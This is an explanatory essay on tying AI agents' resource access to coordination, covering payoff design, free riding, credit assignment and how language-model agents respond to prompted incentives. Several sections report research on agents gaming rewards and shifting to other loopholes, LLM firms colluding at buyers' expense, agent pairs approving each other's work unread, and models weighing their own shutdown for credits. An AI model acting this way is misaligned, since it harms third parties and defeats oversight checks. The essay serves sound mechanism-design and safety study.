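# Making AI agents' access to resources depend on coordination with people and other agents

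## What it means to make access depend on coordination

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal. Most agents today are language models with tools, such as a code editor, a web browser or a way to message other agents. Agents use resources as they work, including computing time, data, money and permission to change files. Whoever deploys an agent can give it these resources outright, or can require it to coordinate with another agent or a person to get them.

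### A compute allowance with three approvals

A software company might put two coding agents and one engineer on a project and give them a shared allowance of computing time. The company's scheduler releases the time only after both agents and the engineer have approved a written plan. The shared allowance is hypothetical, but most of this setting already exists. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an experimental feature in which one session leads a team, the other sessions work independently and message each other, and the engineer can talk to any of them.

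The company is the *principal*, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. The engineer is a *human partner*, a person whose action, information or approval an agent needs in order to obtain a resource. The scheduler applies an *access rule*, which determines when an agent may use a resource. This rule is a *joint condition*, because it is met only if two or more parties each do their part.

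A *payoff* is what a party gains or loses from an outcome, counted in reward, credits or completed work. Suppose the allowance is worth 10 to each of the three parties, and reading the plan properly costs 2. Each party's payoff then depends on what the other two do:

| One party's choice | Both others approve | At least one other withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Read the plan, then approve | 8 | −2 |
| Approve without reading | 10 | 0 |
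| Withhold approval | 0 | 0 |

An *equilibrium* is a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. Everyone withholding approval is an equilibrium, since a lone approval releases nothing. Everyone approving without reading the plan is also an equilibrium, and it gives each party 10. The outcome the company intended, in which all three read the plan, is not an equilibrium, because any one of them gains 2 by skipping the reading.

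The outcome looks somewhat better if a bad plan hurts the parties who approve it. Suppose half of all unread plans turn out to be worthless, and one careful reader is enough to catch and fix the faults. If nobody reads, approving is now worth only 5 on average, so one party does better by reading and getting 8. The other two sign without reading and get 10, which is free riding (sharing in a joint result without contributing to it). This is also an equilibrium, but the rule doesn't determine who reads.

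### What designers tie to coordination, and why

A designer can make four things dependent in this way:

- Reward: the agents' score or payment depends on what they achieve together.
- Information or tools: each party holds something that another needs to finish its task.
- A common pool: many agents draw on one resource, and each use leaves less for the others.
- Permission: an agent may act only after someone else has approved.

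The company's rule combines a common pool with a permission. Such permissions are already in use. In Claude Code's plan mode, according to Anthropic, the model cannot edit files until the engineer accepts its plan. Osmani's *Claude Code Swarms* describes the same restriction between agents, where a teammate can only read files until the lead agent approves its approach. Access to information can also depend on coordination. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), agents complete tasks by requesting pieces of information from whichever agents have them and sending the pieces that others request.

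Designers want access to depend on coordination because it lets them shape a group's behaviour without first working out what goes on inside each model. In *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues argue that agents which each behave well alone can still produce unsafe results together when they share finite tools and compute. Waiting for better models may not help. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which stronger reasoning did not reliably lead to cooperation. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) make a more ambitious, economic case in *Virtual Agent Economies*. They imagine two personal assistants bidding for the same holiday accommodation. One yields, receives compensation in a currency for agents, and spends it on a request that matters more to its own user. Such a currency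 might also buy a compute budget. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) recommends treating agents as rational players and paying them for performance, arguing that this description will fit models better as they improve, though whether it fits them now depends a good deal on how the payment reaches them.

### Three channels through which a rule can act

A training reward changes the model itself. The developer runs the model many times, scores the attempts and adjusts the model's internal weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. If the two coding agents had trained on projects that rewarded only jointly approved plans, they might carry the habit into the company's project even if nobody there mentioned a reward. Such training can produce coordination. In *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, Urgun and Gungor (2026) used a language model to write reward programs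 for cooperating agents, and the agents' task returns and deliveries rose most where the environment forced them to interact. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) found that training against a varied mix of partners was enough to produce cooperation, without a reward specifically for it.

A payoff stated in the prompt, such as ten credits for reaching agreement, doesn't change the model's weights, and it may or may not change what the agent does. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and solving small sudokus. Promising money for correct answers had no detectable effect on accuracy. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) offered three models a choice between packages of work that paid fictional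 credits, and the models consistently chose more credits over fewer when all else was equal. The two results are compatible because a promise can do little to improve the accuracy of a model that already answers as well as it can, but it can still affect which package a model chooses.

Small changes in wording can change how an agent responds to an offer of resources. Perrault and Wilder asked GPT-5.6 Sol whether it would accept its own shutdown so that another instance could gain 10,000 extra credits. It usually accepted when the prompt called the other instance its "continuation" but almost never when the prompt used the word "fork", although the rest of the description was identical.

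An enforced limit restricts what the agent can do, whatever the model is inclined to do. The company's scheduler, for example, blocks the job from starting. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), a set of measures that included reducing access to files and shielding the evaluation cut the rate at which agents exploited loopholes from 6.5% to 0.8%. Task success stayed at about 83%.

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of a rule with penalties working better than a written rule alone. In its market experiment, pairs of language models ran two firms selling the same two products. Each round, each firm chose how much of each product to make, and prices fell as total output rose. Without any rule, half of the 90 runs ended in severe collusion, the highest level on a scale based on how far each firm specialised in one product and how far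 one firm dominated each market. With a written ban in the prompt, the share was still 44%. It fell to 5.6% under a monitoring system that issued warnings, fined firms 35% to 100% of a round's profit and could suspend them.

This is strong evidence that the ban was too weak, but it does not isolate the enforced limit. A fine is still a payoff, and the models read about their standing in a notice every round. Only a suspension, which sets a firm's output to zero, restricts actions outright, and the system imposed 12 of those against 427 fines. The logic of the fines shows what they rely on. They deter collusion if

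$$pS \geq \Delta\pi,$$

where $p$ is the probability that the evidence triggers a sanction, $S$ is the sanction's expected cost and $\Delta\pi$ is the extra profit per round from colluding. The inequality predicts behaviour only for an agent whose choices respond to profit. A suspension needs no such assumption.

For this reason, evidence about one channel does not carry over to another. Belotti and colleagues' null result concerns promises made to models that were already trained, so it doesn't show what the same payment would do as a training reward. Perrault and Wilder leave open whether conclusions hold better outside the experiment when a model is prompted to act as if it had an incentive or when it is trained to have one. If an agent never overspends under a hard cap, its spending doesn't show whether it would be frugal without the cap. Even behaviour learned in training can depend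 on a sentence in the prompt. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two models trained with a prompt that disclosed a loophole used it nearly every time, but almost stopped when the experimenters removed the disclosure.

### Changed behaviour or a displaced exploit

The main worry about joint conditions is that agents will game them, meeting the letter of a condition without producing what the designer wanted. For example, two agents can satisfy the company's scheduler by signing each other's plans without reading them. The remedy depends on where the weakness lies. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flaws in what a designer rewards from gaps in the environment, though it grants that the line between them is fuzzy. The company would have to change what it rewards to stop agents from signing plans unread, and repair the scheduler's software to stop them from forging each other's signatures. Repairs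 don't always remove the exploit. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes simulated rule systems, including drug patents and credit cards, that went through up to 100 rounds of patching. Later outputs often kept the same exploit while looking more compliant with the wording of the patches.

A fall in one kind of cheating is therefore weak evidence that an agent has stopped cheating, since it may have moved to another exploit. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) deliberately caused such a shift by training a coding model on a faulty test suite with three known loopholes and closing two of them partway through. When they closed the two loopholes, about 40% of the model's solutions were exploits. Sixty training steps later, 49% to 61% of solutions exploited the remaining loophole, depending on which one was left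 open, and these made up 85% to 91% of all the cheating.

One test is whether the intended result improves along with the measured condition. In Beigi and colleagues' main training run, the score on the faulty tests climbed to 0.86, while the score on a complete test suite peaked at 0.49 and then fell to 0.12. The software company measures whether a project has three approvals, but the result it wants is a sound project within the allowance. Anthropic's guidance on plan mode suggests checking how many rounds of rework each change needs and how often the finished change still matches the approved plan.

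Another test is whether coordination harms third parties. The colluding firms in Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' market coordinated very well, even though they couldn't talk to each other. Their average total profit was about 79,800 without rules and 66,800 under sanctions, though fines account for part of the difference. In a market of this kind, the extra profit comes from charging buyers higher prices, so the two firms would score well on a measure of cooperation that left out the buyers.

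It also matters whether the behaviour lasts when the designer relaxes the rule or changes the setting. In an experiment by Beigi and colleagues, honest behaviour lasted only while it was rewarded. Exploits fell from 40% of solutions to 3% when they switched their model to the complete tests. When they brought back the faulty tests, exploits returned to 25% within 22 training steps, while a model starting fresh took 164 steps to reach that level.

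Agents can also keep using an exploit after it stops being rewarded, as Cahyono (2026) found in *Sticky Collusion*, a small study with 15 saved histories for each of three models. Two agents checked each other's work under a rule that an approval must rest on the partner's complete log. The logs ran to thousands of characters and the agents could exchange only a few hundred, so they could follow the rule only by rejecting. The reward favoured approval, and pairs learned to approve anyway, much like the company's unread signature. After a notice that the reward had stopped, both agents still approved in 56%, 100% and 97% of episodes for the three models respectively.

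The persistence of a behaviour thus does not show whether it is good, and the designer has to find out what sustains it. Here the agents' memory of their past dealings was partly responsible, since wiping it ended the mutual approvals in every case. The impossible rule also contributed. When Cahyono announced that complete logs would now fit and planted faulty work, agents with their memories intact accepted that work in only 2 of 135 cases.

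## Joint payment, free riding and credit for each agent's work

When agents produce something together, the designer has to decide how to divide the reward. A small example is enough to compare the main ways. Two agents share a project. Each can work, at a cost of 4, or stay idle at no cost. The output is worth 12 if both work, 6 if only one does and 0 if neither does. The cost could represent tokens spent or credits an agent could have earned on another task. An agent's payoff is its payment minus its cost.

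The pair does best when both work, because 12 minus two costs of 4 leaves 4. If only one works, 2 is left, and if neither works, nothing is left.

### Equal shares and all-or-nothing payment

The designer could split whatever the agents produce equally. Alternatively, it could set a joint condition and pay each agent 6 only if both work. One agent's payoffs under the two rules are:

| Rule and choice | Partner works | Partner stays idle |
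|---|---|---|
| Equal split: work | 2 | −1 |
| Equal split: stay idle | 3 | 0 |
| Paid only if both work: work | 2 | −4 |
| Paid only if both work: stay idle | 0 | 0 |

Under the equal split, an agent does better by staying idle whatever its partner does. It gets 3 instead of 2 if its partner works, and 0 instead of −1 if its partner stays idle. Both agents therefore stay idle and get nothing, though each would get 2 if both worked. This happens because an agent that works bears the full cost of 4 but receives only half of the 6 it adds.

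Under the joint condition, an agent that slacks off while its partner works saves 4 and loses 6. Both working is now an equilibrium. But neither working is also an equilibrium, because a lone worker spends 4 and gets nothing back. The right choice depends on the probability $p$ that the partner works. Working pays if

$$6p - 4 \geq 0, \quad \text{so} \quad p \geq \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

An agent that thinks its partner is as likely to work as not should stay idle. The joint condition removes the reason to free ride only for agents that are fairly confident the other will work.

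The threshold is the cost divided by the payment, so the designer can lower it by paying more. Paying each agent 8 would lower it to 1/2, but the total payment would be 16 for an output worth 12. Letting the agents move in turn is cheaper. If the second agent can see whether the first has worked, it will work exactly when the first has, which gives the first agent a good reason to start. Taking turns doesn't help under the equal split, because the second agent stays idle whatever the first does.

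### Why the designer has to withhold output

If only one agent works, the output is 6, but under the joint condition neither agent receives it. Bengt Holmström showed in 1982 that a designer often can't avoid withholding something. He studied moral hazard in teams, the temptation to slack off when nobody can observe effort. In his model, each member chooses how hard to work, and payments can depend only on the team's total output. Holmström proved that if the members always divide the entire output among themselves, no way of dividing it makes the efficient level of effort an equilibrium.

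Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, gives a full version of the proof. Let $s_i(x)$ be member $i$'s payment when total output is $x$. Dividing everything means that

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i(x) = x \quad \text{for every } x.$$

Suppose one member slackens a little, so that output falls by a small amount $\varepsilon$. Nobody can tell who did it, so to deter every member, each member's pay must fall by at least what that member would save by slackening. At the efficient level of effort, slackening saves a member about as much as it takes from output, which is $\varepsilon$. Total pay must therefore fall by about $n\varepsilon$. But if the members always share the whole output, total pay falls by only $\varepsilon$, which is too little whenever there are two or more members. Border notes that a shorter proof using calculus would cover only smooth payment rules, whereas this argument also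 covers rules with jumps.

The same arithmetic applies to the two-agent project. Staying idle saves an agent 4, so each agent's payment must fall by at least 4 when output drops from 12 to 6. Total pay must therefore fall from 12 to 4 or less, leaving at least 2 of the remaining 6 unpaid. Withholding all 6 is better because each agent then needs less confidence that its partner will work. The required probability is 2/3 if neither agent is paid when only one works, 3/4 if each is paid 1, and 1 if each is paid 2.

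A designer willing to withhold output can choose among many payment rules. In Border's example, each member receives a fixed bonus larger than its cost of effort if output reaches the efficient level, and nothing otherwise. For the project, the bonus could be 5 each when output reaches 12.

The rule is hard to stick to. Once an output of 6 exists, the designer may be tempted to share it out after all, and agents that expect this have the same incentives as under an equal split. The designer may also have a reason to want one agent to fall short, because if it pays 6 each, it keeps nothing when both agents work and 6 when only one does. These problems matter more when the payment is compute or money than in training, where the reward is only a number and a developer loses nothing by setting it to zero.

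Holmström's theorem is also limited because its proof relies on members being able to reduce their effort slightly, whereas the agents in the example either work or don't. If a lone agent could produce only 2, the equal split would pay each agent 6 when both work and 1 when only one does. If one agent works, the other would gain 5 by working too, which exceeds the cost of 4, so both working would be an equilibrium without withholding anything. Withholding is most useful when each agent's part has value on its own.

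Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, showed that Holmström's remedy doesn't generally work for risk-averse agents, which would give up some average payoff to avoid a gamble. But risk aversion also makes it easier to deter slacking while still paying out the full output. Rasmusen's "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one member when output is low, achieves efficient effort in a wider range of cases than any other such contract. In the two-agent project, a lottery might make one agent pay a fine of 20 and give the other the fine plus the output of 6. Each agent would still get 3 on average, as under the equal split, so an agent that cares only about averages would go on free riding, but a risk-averse agent might work to avoid the lottery.

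### What happens as the group grows

All-or-nothing payment becomes less reliable in larger groups. If five partners each deliver 90% of the time, independently of one another, all five deliver only about 59% of the time ($0.9^5 \approx 0.59$).

The incentive to work also weakens as the group grows. Suppose each partner still faces a cost of 4 and a payment of 6. In a pair, a partner that delivers 90% of the time is well above the threshold of 2/3. In a group of five, an agent needs all four of its partners to deliver, which happens only 65.6% of the time if each delivers 90% of the time. That is just below 2/3, so the agent should stay idle. In a group of ten, each partner would have to deliver almost 96% of the time to make working worthwhile.

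If everyone were paid when at least four of the five deliver, the group could tolerate one accidental failure and would succeed about 92% of the time, provided that everyone kept working. But an agent's own work would then affect the payment only when exactly three of the other four deliver, which happens 29% of the time. Working would add about 1.75 to its expected payment and cost 4, so each agent would gain by free riding.

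*Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts* (Rasmusen and Zenger, 1990) argues that small teams of human workers can have more efficient incentive contracts than large ones when the employer sees only their joint output. The paper reports that data from a US population survey are consistent with this.

Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, develops this into a theory of how many AI agents a designer should put on a task. Each agent $i$ chooses an effort $e_i$ at a cost of $\tfrac{1}{2}c\,e_i^2$, so extra effort becomes steadily more expensive. The designer sees only a noisy total,

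$$y = \sum_i e_i + \varepsilon,$$

where the noise $\varepsilon$ has variance $G(n)\sigma^2$. The factor $\sigma^2$ is the basic uncertainty of measurement, and $G(n)$ grows at an increasing rate with the number of agents $n$. Each agent receives a fixed payment plus a bonus of $b$ for every unit of $y$. Agents are risk averse to a degree $r$, so the designer has to compensate them for noise in their pay. If a unit of output sells for $q$, the best bonus for a team of a given size is

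$$b = \frac{q}{1 + r\,c\,G(n)\,\sigma^2}.$$

For a fixed team, the bonus should therefore be weaker when measurement is noisier. A designer that can also change the number of agents should mainly adjust that number. For example, if $G(n)$ grows with the square of $n$, the best bonus is half the price of output however noisy the measurement is, while doubling $\sigma$ halves the best team size, such as from eight agents to four.

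Such a contract pays out more in bonuses than the team's extra output is worth. If each of four agents gets a bonus of half the price, each additional unit earns the designer $q$ and costs it $2q$ in bonuses. The designer recovers the money through negative fixed payments, which are a kind of entry fee. Credits make this fee easy to arrange, but an agent that starts with nothing can't pay it.

Ray also considers a supervisor, which may be another AI agent, that spends resources on measuring the team's output more accurately. The supervisor's pay depends on the measured output and it too is risk averse, so it has a reason to reduce the measurement noise. Cheaper supervision makes larger teams worthwhile. Hiring a supervisor makes sense only at intermediate noise levels, because a fixed monitoring system is good enough when noise is very low, and the supervisor costs too much to motivate when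 noise is very high.

These results are mathematical, with no experiments on AI agents. The advice on team size depends heavily on risk aversion, and as $r$ approaches zero in the model, the best team size grows without limit. Ray assumes agents are risk-averse because a run of low payoffs could use up an agent's budget and force it to shut down. That is plausible for an agent that pays for its own compute, but it need not hold for one that can run out of credits without being shut down.

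### Paying each agent for what it adds

If the designer can tell who did what, it doesn't have to pay on the total alone. Working out how much each agent contributed to a joint result is called credit assignment. One approach is to pay each agent its marginal contribution, meaning the output of the whole group minus the output the group would have had without that agent. Researchers who train groups of agents call this a difference reward:

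$$D_i = V(\text{everyone}) - V(\text{everyone except } i),$$

where $V$ is the value of the output.

In the two-agent project, the difference reward pays each worker 12 − 6 = 6 if both work and 6 − 0 = 6 if only one does. An idle agent gets nothing. An agent is therefore left with 2 after its cost if it works and 0 if it stays idle, whatever its partner does. Total payments also equal total output. This doesn't contradict Holmström's theorem, which concerns payments that depend only on total output, because the difference reward also uses information about who worked.

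The payments add up to the value of the output because the agents' contributions are independent. If each agent could produce only 2 alone, each one's marginal contribution would be 12 − 2 = 10. The designer would then owe 20 for an output worth 12, because it would be paying twice for the value the agents create only by working together.

The Shapley value avoids this by paying each agent the average of what it would add on joining the project, taken over every possible order in which the agents could join one at a time. If one agent alone produces 2 and two together produce 12, the first to join adds 2 and the second adds 10, so each is paid 6. The payments always add up to the output.

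The table compares four rules by how likely an agent must think it is that its partner will work before working is worthwhile:

| Rule | A lone agent produces 6 | A lone agent produces 2 | Total paid if both work, in the second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | Never worthwhile | 3/4 | 12 |
| Paid only if both work | 2/3 | 2/3 | 12 |
| Difference reward | Always worthwhile | 1/4 | 20 |
| Shapley value | Always worthwhile | 1/2 | 12 |

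The Shapley value can encourage agents to duplicate work, although it looks like the better choice here. Suppose one agent alone could produce 10, a second would raise the total only to 12, and each agent's work costs 4. The second agent should stay idle because it would add only 2. A difference reward would pay it 2, which is too little to make it work. The Shapley value would pay it 6, the average of 10 and 2, so it would join in and reduce what the pair has left after costs from 6 to 4. The difference reward gives each agent the right incentive, but the output can't always cover it, as it can the Shapley value. In training, rewards don't come out of the output, so the difference reward has the advantage.

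Difference rewards and Shapley values both require the designer to estimate what the project would have produced without a given agent, and the designer may have to run the project again to do so. Difference rewards need one such estimate for each agent, while an exact Shapley value needs the output of every possible subgroup, which means 1,024 combinations for ten agents. The remaining agents might also have behaved differently if they had known they were working alone. Basing rewards on these estimates also gives an agent a reason to make itself indispensable. Suppose an agent and its partner produce 12 together, and the partner could produce 6 alone. If the agent could reduce that 6 to 2, perhaps by keeping its notes to itself, its difference reward would rise from 6 to 10. An alternative that needs less computation is to reward a visible step towards the result, such as sharing information.

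### Lazy agents in training

In training, poor credit assignment can produce an agent that contributes almost nothing, which researchers call the lazy agent problem. The problem is older than language-model teams and arises easily when agents are rewarded only for the group's final result. An agent that happens to do nothing while its partner succeeds gets the same score as its partner, so training reinforces doing nothing. In 2018, Sunehag and colleagues published value decomposition, a method that addresses credit assignment by splitting the group's score into a separate share for each agent.

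Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found that when two language-model agents were trained to solve mathematics problems together, one became lazy. The first agent planned the solution and checked progress, and the second carried out the steps. They took turns, and every turn received the same credit, based only on the final answer. The second agent often left its replies blank, or copied or summarised what the planner had written. The researchers had reason to expect that taking turns would prevent this, since a useless reply leaves the next agent with less to go on. To measure each agent's contribution, they blocked the model from attending to one step and checked how much its prediction of the next step changed. By this measure, the second agent's influence fell almost to zero during training.

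The lazy pair did worse than a single agent. Averaged over seven mathematics benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to work alone scored 55.1%. The trained pair scored 52.0%, not much above the 50.2% of an untrained pair. An instruction not to give trivial replies slightly raised the trained pair's score on one benchmark, MATH500, from 74.4% to 75.6%.

Zhang and colleagues explain this by a detail of the training formula rather than by the equal credit itself. The formula divides the learning signal by the number of turns, so each turn gets a weight of 1/2 in a successful attempt with two turns and 1/4 in one with four. Training therefore reinforces short successes more strongly, and attempts with a lazy agent tended to be shorter early in training. The argument works only for successes. The formula also gives short failures a larger weight, which should discourage them more than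 long ones, although Zhang and colleagues state that short failures are penalised less.

Removing the division helped but wasn't enough. The researchers also gave each step extra credit according to its influence on the next one, averaged over similar steps in other attempts, a method they describe as inspired by the Shapley value. They also trained the agent carrying out the steps to discard its earlier work and start again when useful. With all three changes, the pair averaged 58.4% and overtook the single agent. The researchers then left out each change in turn. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, the full method scored 52.3%, compared with 47.9% with the original division, 45.3% without credit for influence and 50.6% without restarts. The ranking was similar on three other benchmarks, but one of them, AIME24, has only 30 problems, so the fall there from 20% to 13.3% is a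 difference of two answers.

These results support giving agents separate credit, but influence is only a rough substitute for contribution. A difference reward depends on whether the final output would have been worse without the agent, while the influence measure captures whether the agent changed its partner's next step. A misleading message can change that step as much as a helpful one, so without the score for the final answer, the influence measure might reward faked cooperation.

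Laziness here also differs from free riding in the two-agent project, where idle agents save a cost of 4. The training reward included no penalty for effort. Both agents ran on the same model weights with different instructions, so neither had a separate interest. The laziness came from how training distributed credit. A stricter joint condition would probably not have fixed it, since the reward already depended on the pair's shared answer.

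### Training rewards designed for cooperation

Liang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Everyone Contributes!*, tackled free riding more directly, with a reward that includes a cost of effort. Their method, MAC-SPGG, builds on the public goods game, in which each player pays privately for a contribution that benefits everyone. Three language models work on a task one after another. Each sees either the previous model's contribution or all the earlier ones, and the last model's answer is the team's answer. Agent $i$ receives

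$$R_i = -\ell_i + \gamma\,\frac{c_i^2}{B} + \frac{\rho}{n}\,C - P\cdot\mathbf{1}(C < B).$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the amount of resources the agent uses for its contribution, which can be measured in tokens, and $c_i$ is the score for the contribution's quality. The score of the final answer is $C$, and $B$ is the score needed for success. The second term is a bonus for the agent's own work, and the third is its share of the joint result among $n$ agents. The last term is a penalty $P$ that every agent receives if the team fails. The designer sets the weights $\gamma$ and $\rho$.

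Liang and colleagues prove that with large enough weights and a large enough penalty, only one equilibrium holds up at every stage of the sequence, and in it every agent contributes and the team succeeds. A central condition is that $\rho/n$ exceeds the cost of an extra unit of quality. In the two-agent project, suppose the designer multiplies the output by $\rho$ before splitting it equally. An agent then gains $3\rho$ by working, which exceeds its cost of 4 once $\rho$ is above 4/3. This removes the incentive to free ride, but the designer has to hand out more than 16 for an output worth 12. A developer can do that with training rewards, but a designer who rewards agents with compute would need a subsidy.

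The theorem also assumes that each model's contribution has at least some minimum positive quality, because language models usually produce something when prompted. It therefore partly assumes its conclusion that everyone contributes.

The experiments used the rewards to train a controller for each model, which chose the settings under which the model wrote its contribution. One team consisted of Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1-8B and the much smaller SmolLM2-1.7B. When each model saw only the previous contribution, the method raised this team's accuracy from 79% to 93% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 72% to 78% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. A team of three copies of Qwen3-8B improved from 77% to 94% on GSM8K and from 71% to 78% on MMLU.

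Qwen3-8B alone scored 92% on GSM8K when given a few worked examples, so most of the method's gain on that benchmark made up for what the models lost by working as an untrained team. The order of the models also mattered a great deal. When SmolLM2 went last, accuracy fell to between 61% and 72% on GSM8K and between 44% and 56% on MMLU, even with the cooperative reward. The reward couldn't make up for giving the final answer to a model that wasn't good enough to write it. Because these scores measure the team's answers rather than each model's effort, they can't establish that the method worked by reducing free riding.

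A designer can also search for a good reward instead of deriving one. Urgun and Gungor had a language model write reward programs and tested them on pairs of agents in Overcooked, a kitchen simulation where two cooks prepare and deliver soup. The agents were small neural networks rather than language models. Both received 20 points for each soup delivered, and the generated program added a separate reward for each agent along the way. For each kitchen, the language model wrote two rounds of four candidate programs, and the researchers trained a new pair of agents with each program. They selected programs only by the points earned from deliveries, so the rewards a program added did not count toward its score.

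In a kitchen where the agents had to pass ingredients to each other, the average score rose from 32 with the delivery reward alone to 103 with the best program from the second round. In a ring-shaped kitchen where they easily blocked each other, it rose from 13 to 153. In an open but cramped kitchen, it rose less, from 148 to 188. Urgun and Gungor describe the gain in the ring-shaped kitchen as a nearly twelvefold rise in deliveries, which matches the scores. However, they report a baseline of 0.15 deliveries, which at 20 points each would give a score of only 3. A baseline of 0.65 deliveries would match both the score of 13 and the twelvefold rise.

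In the kitchen that required handovers, later programs also divided the extra rewards more evenly between the two agents. This fits the idea that both sides of a handover need their own credit, since a cook that learns to pass ingredients is of little use until its partner learns to collect them. But the baseline agents received no reward before the first delivery, so any sensible reward for intermediate steps might have helped them. Isolating the effect of dividing credit well would require a comparison in which both agents received the same intermediate rewards.

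## How language-model agents respond to stated payoffs, contracts and mediators

A designer who deploys a finished model usually can't retrain it, so they have to state any payoffs in the prompt. The designer can then use game theory to work out what an agent should do, but only if the agent's preferences match the stated payoffs.

### Whether finished models act on payoffs in a prompt

Perrault and Wilder measured how much a model would give up for another model. In their simulation, each model has a balance of credits, pays 10 credits a round for its compute, and shuts down if the balance falls below zero. In one set of choices, a model could either let another model earn 40 credits or earn some amount itself. The researchers varied that amount until the model picked each option about half the time. A model that splits its choices evenly at 20 credits gives the other model's credits half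 the weight of its own.

GPT-5.6 Sol valued the other model's credits as highly as its own when the prompt described that model as its continuation, its fork or a model with similar goals. It valued other models' credits less. GLM 5.3 behaved much like Sol. Claude Fable 5.1 valued nearly every other model's credits as highly as its own. It accepted its own shutdown to earn the other model 10,000 credits, and it turned down 100 credits for itself if taking them would shut the other model down. It was less protective of a model that supposedly spent its spare credits on video games.

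A model might give away credits because a richer partner could be useful later, so Perrault and Wilder also tested whether models would give up work they preferred, with pay fixed at 10 credits each. Sol preferred labelling data to tutoring. It could keep six labelling tasks and leave the other model with six tutoring tasks, or take on one or two tutoring tasks itself so that the other model got two or four labelling tasks. It gave up labelling tasks about half the time for its continuation and less often for others. Fable preferred variety, and it nearly always accepted more monotonous work so that the other model could have more varied work.

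Sol and GLM became more generous when the prompt said that future partners would see their choices, while Fable hardly changed. Another version kept the credits the same, but its prompt said that the models were in a training evaluation and that their reward was the average number of credits they accumulated. Sol became much less generous, even to most copies of itself, and Fable began to favour its copies over other models. Perrault and Wilder expect results from any one such setting to poorly predict behaviour in others.

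A role description can outweigh a stated payoff. In *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026) had four agents play an industrialist, a government, an environmental activist and a citizen in 53 invented policy scenarios. Each agent chose once between two actions, such as polluting or producing cleanly, and the four choices together determined everyone's payoff. The researchers varied whether the prompt described each role's motives and whether it included the full payoff table.

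In 12 scenarios, the equilibrium was for everyone to choose the environmentally harmful action. Agents with role descriptions almost never reached it, even when they could see the payoff table. With the table but no role descriptions, Qwen2.5-32B reached it in 90% of runs and Qwen2.5-7B in 65%, while Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B never did.

Results from the other 41 scenarios count against the idea that the Qwen models follow payoffs when they have no role descriptions. In those scenarios the environmentally friendly outcome was an equilibrium, and Qwen2.5-32B without role descriptions reached equilibrium in 96.1% of runs when it couldn't see the payoffs but only 16.6% when it could. Agents that used the payoff table well shouldn't have done so much worse with it. Manoranjan and Gaikwad acknowledge that a table with 16 combinations of actions may be too much for the models to process. These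 are small, older models, and larger ones may cope better.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found that some models trained to reason at length before answering became free riders in a public goods game. Seven copies of a model played for 15 rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens a round and chose how many to contribute to a fund, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. A contributed token therefore added 1.6 to the group's total but returned only 0.23 to the contributor. Agents could also join a group whose members could pay to reward or punish each other.

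OpenAI's o1-mini contributed a quarter of its tokens or less in 69% of its decisions, and o1-preview did so in 51%. Four models without the o1 models' reasoning training, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, never contributed so little. They also earned more, with GPT-4o averaging 48.1 tokens per round compared with 39.8 for o1-mini. Other reasoning models behaved differently. At medium reasoning effort, o3-mini never contributed so little, but at high effort it did in 30% of decisions. The o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini results each come from a single run.

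The prompts in that experiment didn't give the agents a goal. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told each model to maximise its own points, and the difference between reasoning and non-reasoning models largely disappeared. In games played only once, recent models of both kinds almost always made the selfish choice. GPT-4o free-rode about 80% of the time in a public goods game. That game had no later rounds or punishments, so the instruction may not fully explain the change. Still, a designer can't assume that an agent that cooperates when given no goal will also cooperate when told to maximise a score.

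### Repetition and reputation

The prisoner's dilemma shows what a designer can do about such agents. Each of two agents has 1 credit. It can defect by keeping the credit, or cooperate by giving it up so that its partner receives 2. One agent's payoffs are:

| Choice | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

Defecting earns an agent 1 credit more whatever its partner does. If both agents care only about their own credits, they therefore defect and get 1 each, though both would get 2 by cooperating. An agent that values its partner's credits at more than half its own would cooperate anyway, because it gives up 1 credit and its partner gains 2. By this measure, Fable would cooperate with almost anyone in the setting Perrault and Wilder tested. A purely self-interested agent needs another reason to cooperate.

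One option is to have the same agents play repeatedly. Suppose that after each round there is a probability $\delta$ of another, and that each agent cooperates until its partner defects, then defects from then on. An agent that always cooperates gets 2 per round. An agent that defects gets 3 once and 1 in each later round. Cooperating pays if

$$\frac{2}{1-\delta} \geq 3 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}, \quad \text{so} \quad \delta \geq \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

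If the probability of another round is 80%, cooperating earns 10 credits on average and defecting earns 7. The agents have to recognise each other and remember past rounds, but nobody has to enforce anything. They also must not know which round is the last. An agent has nothing to lose by defecting in a known final round, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first round.

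If agents change partners every round, a cheated agent may never get the chance to retaliate, but a record of past behaviour lets other agents retaliate instead. If every later partner defects against a known cheat, the cheat loses as much as it would in repeated play with the same partner, and cooperation is again worthwhile when $\delta$ is at least 1/2.

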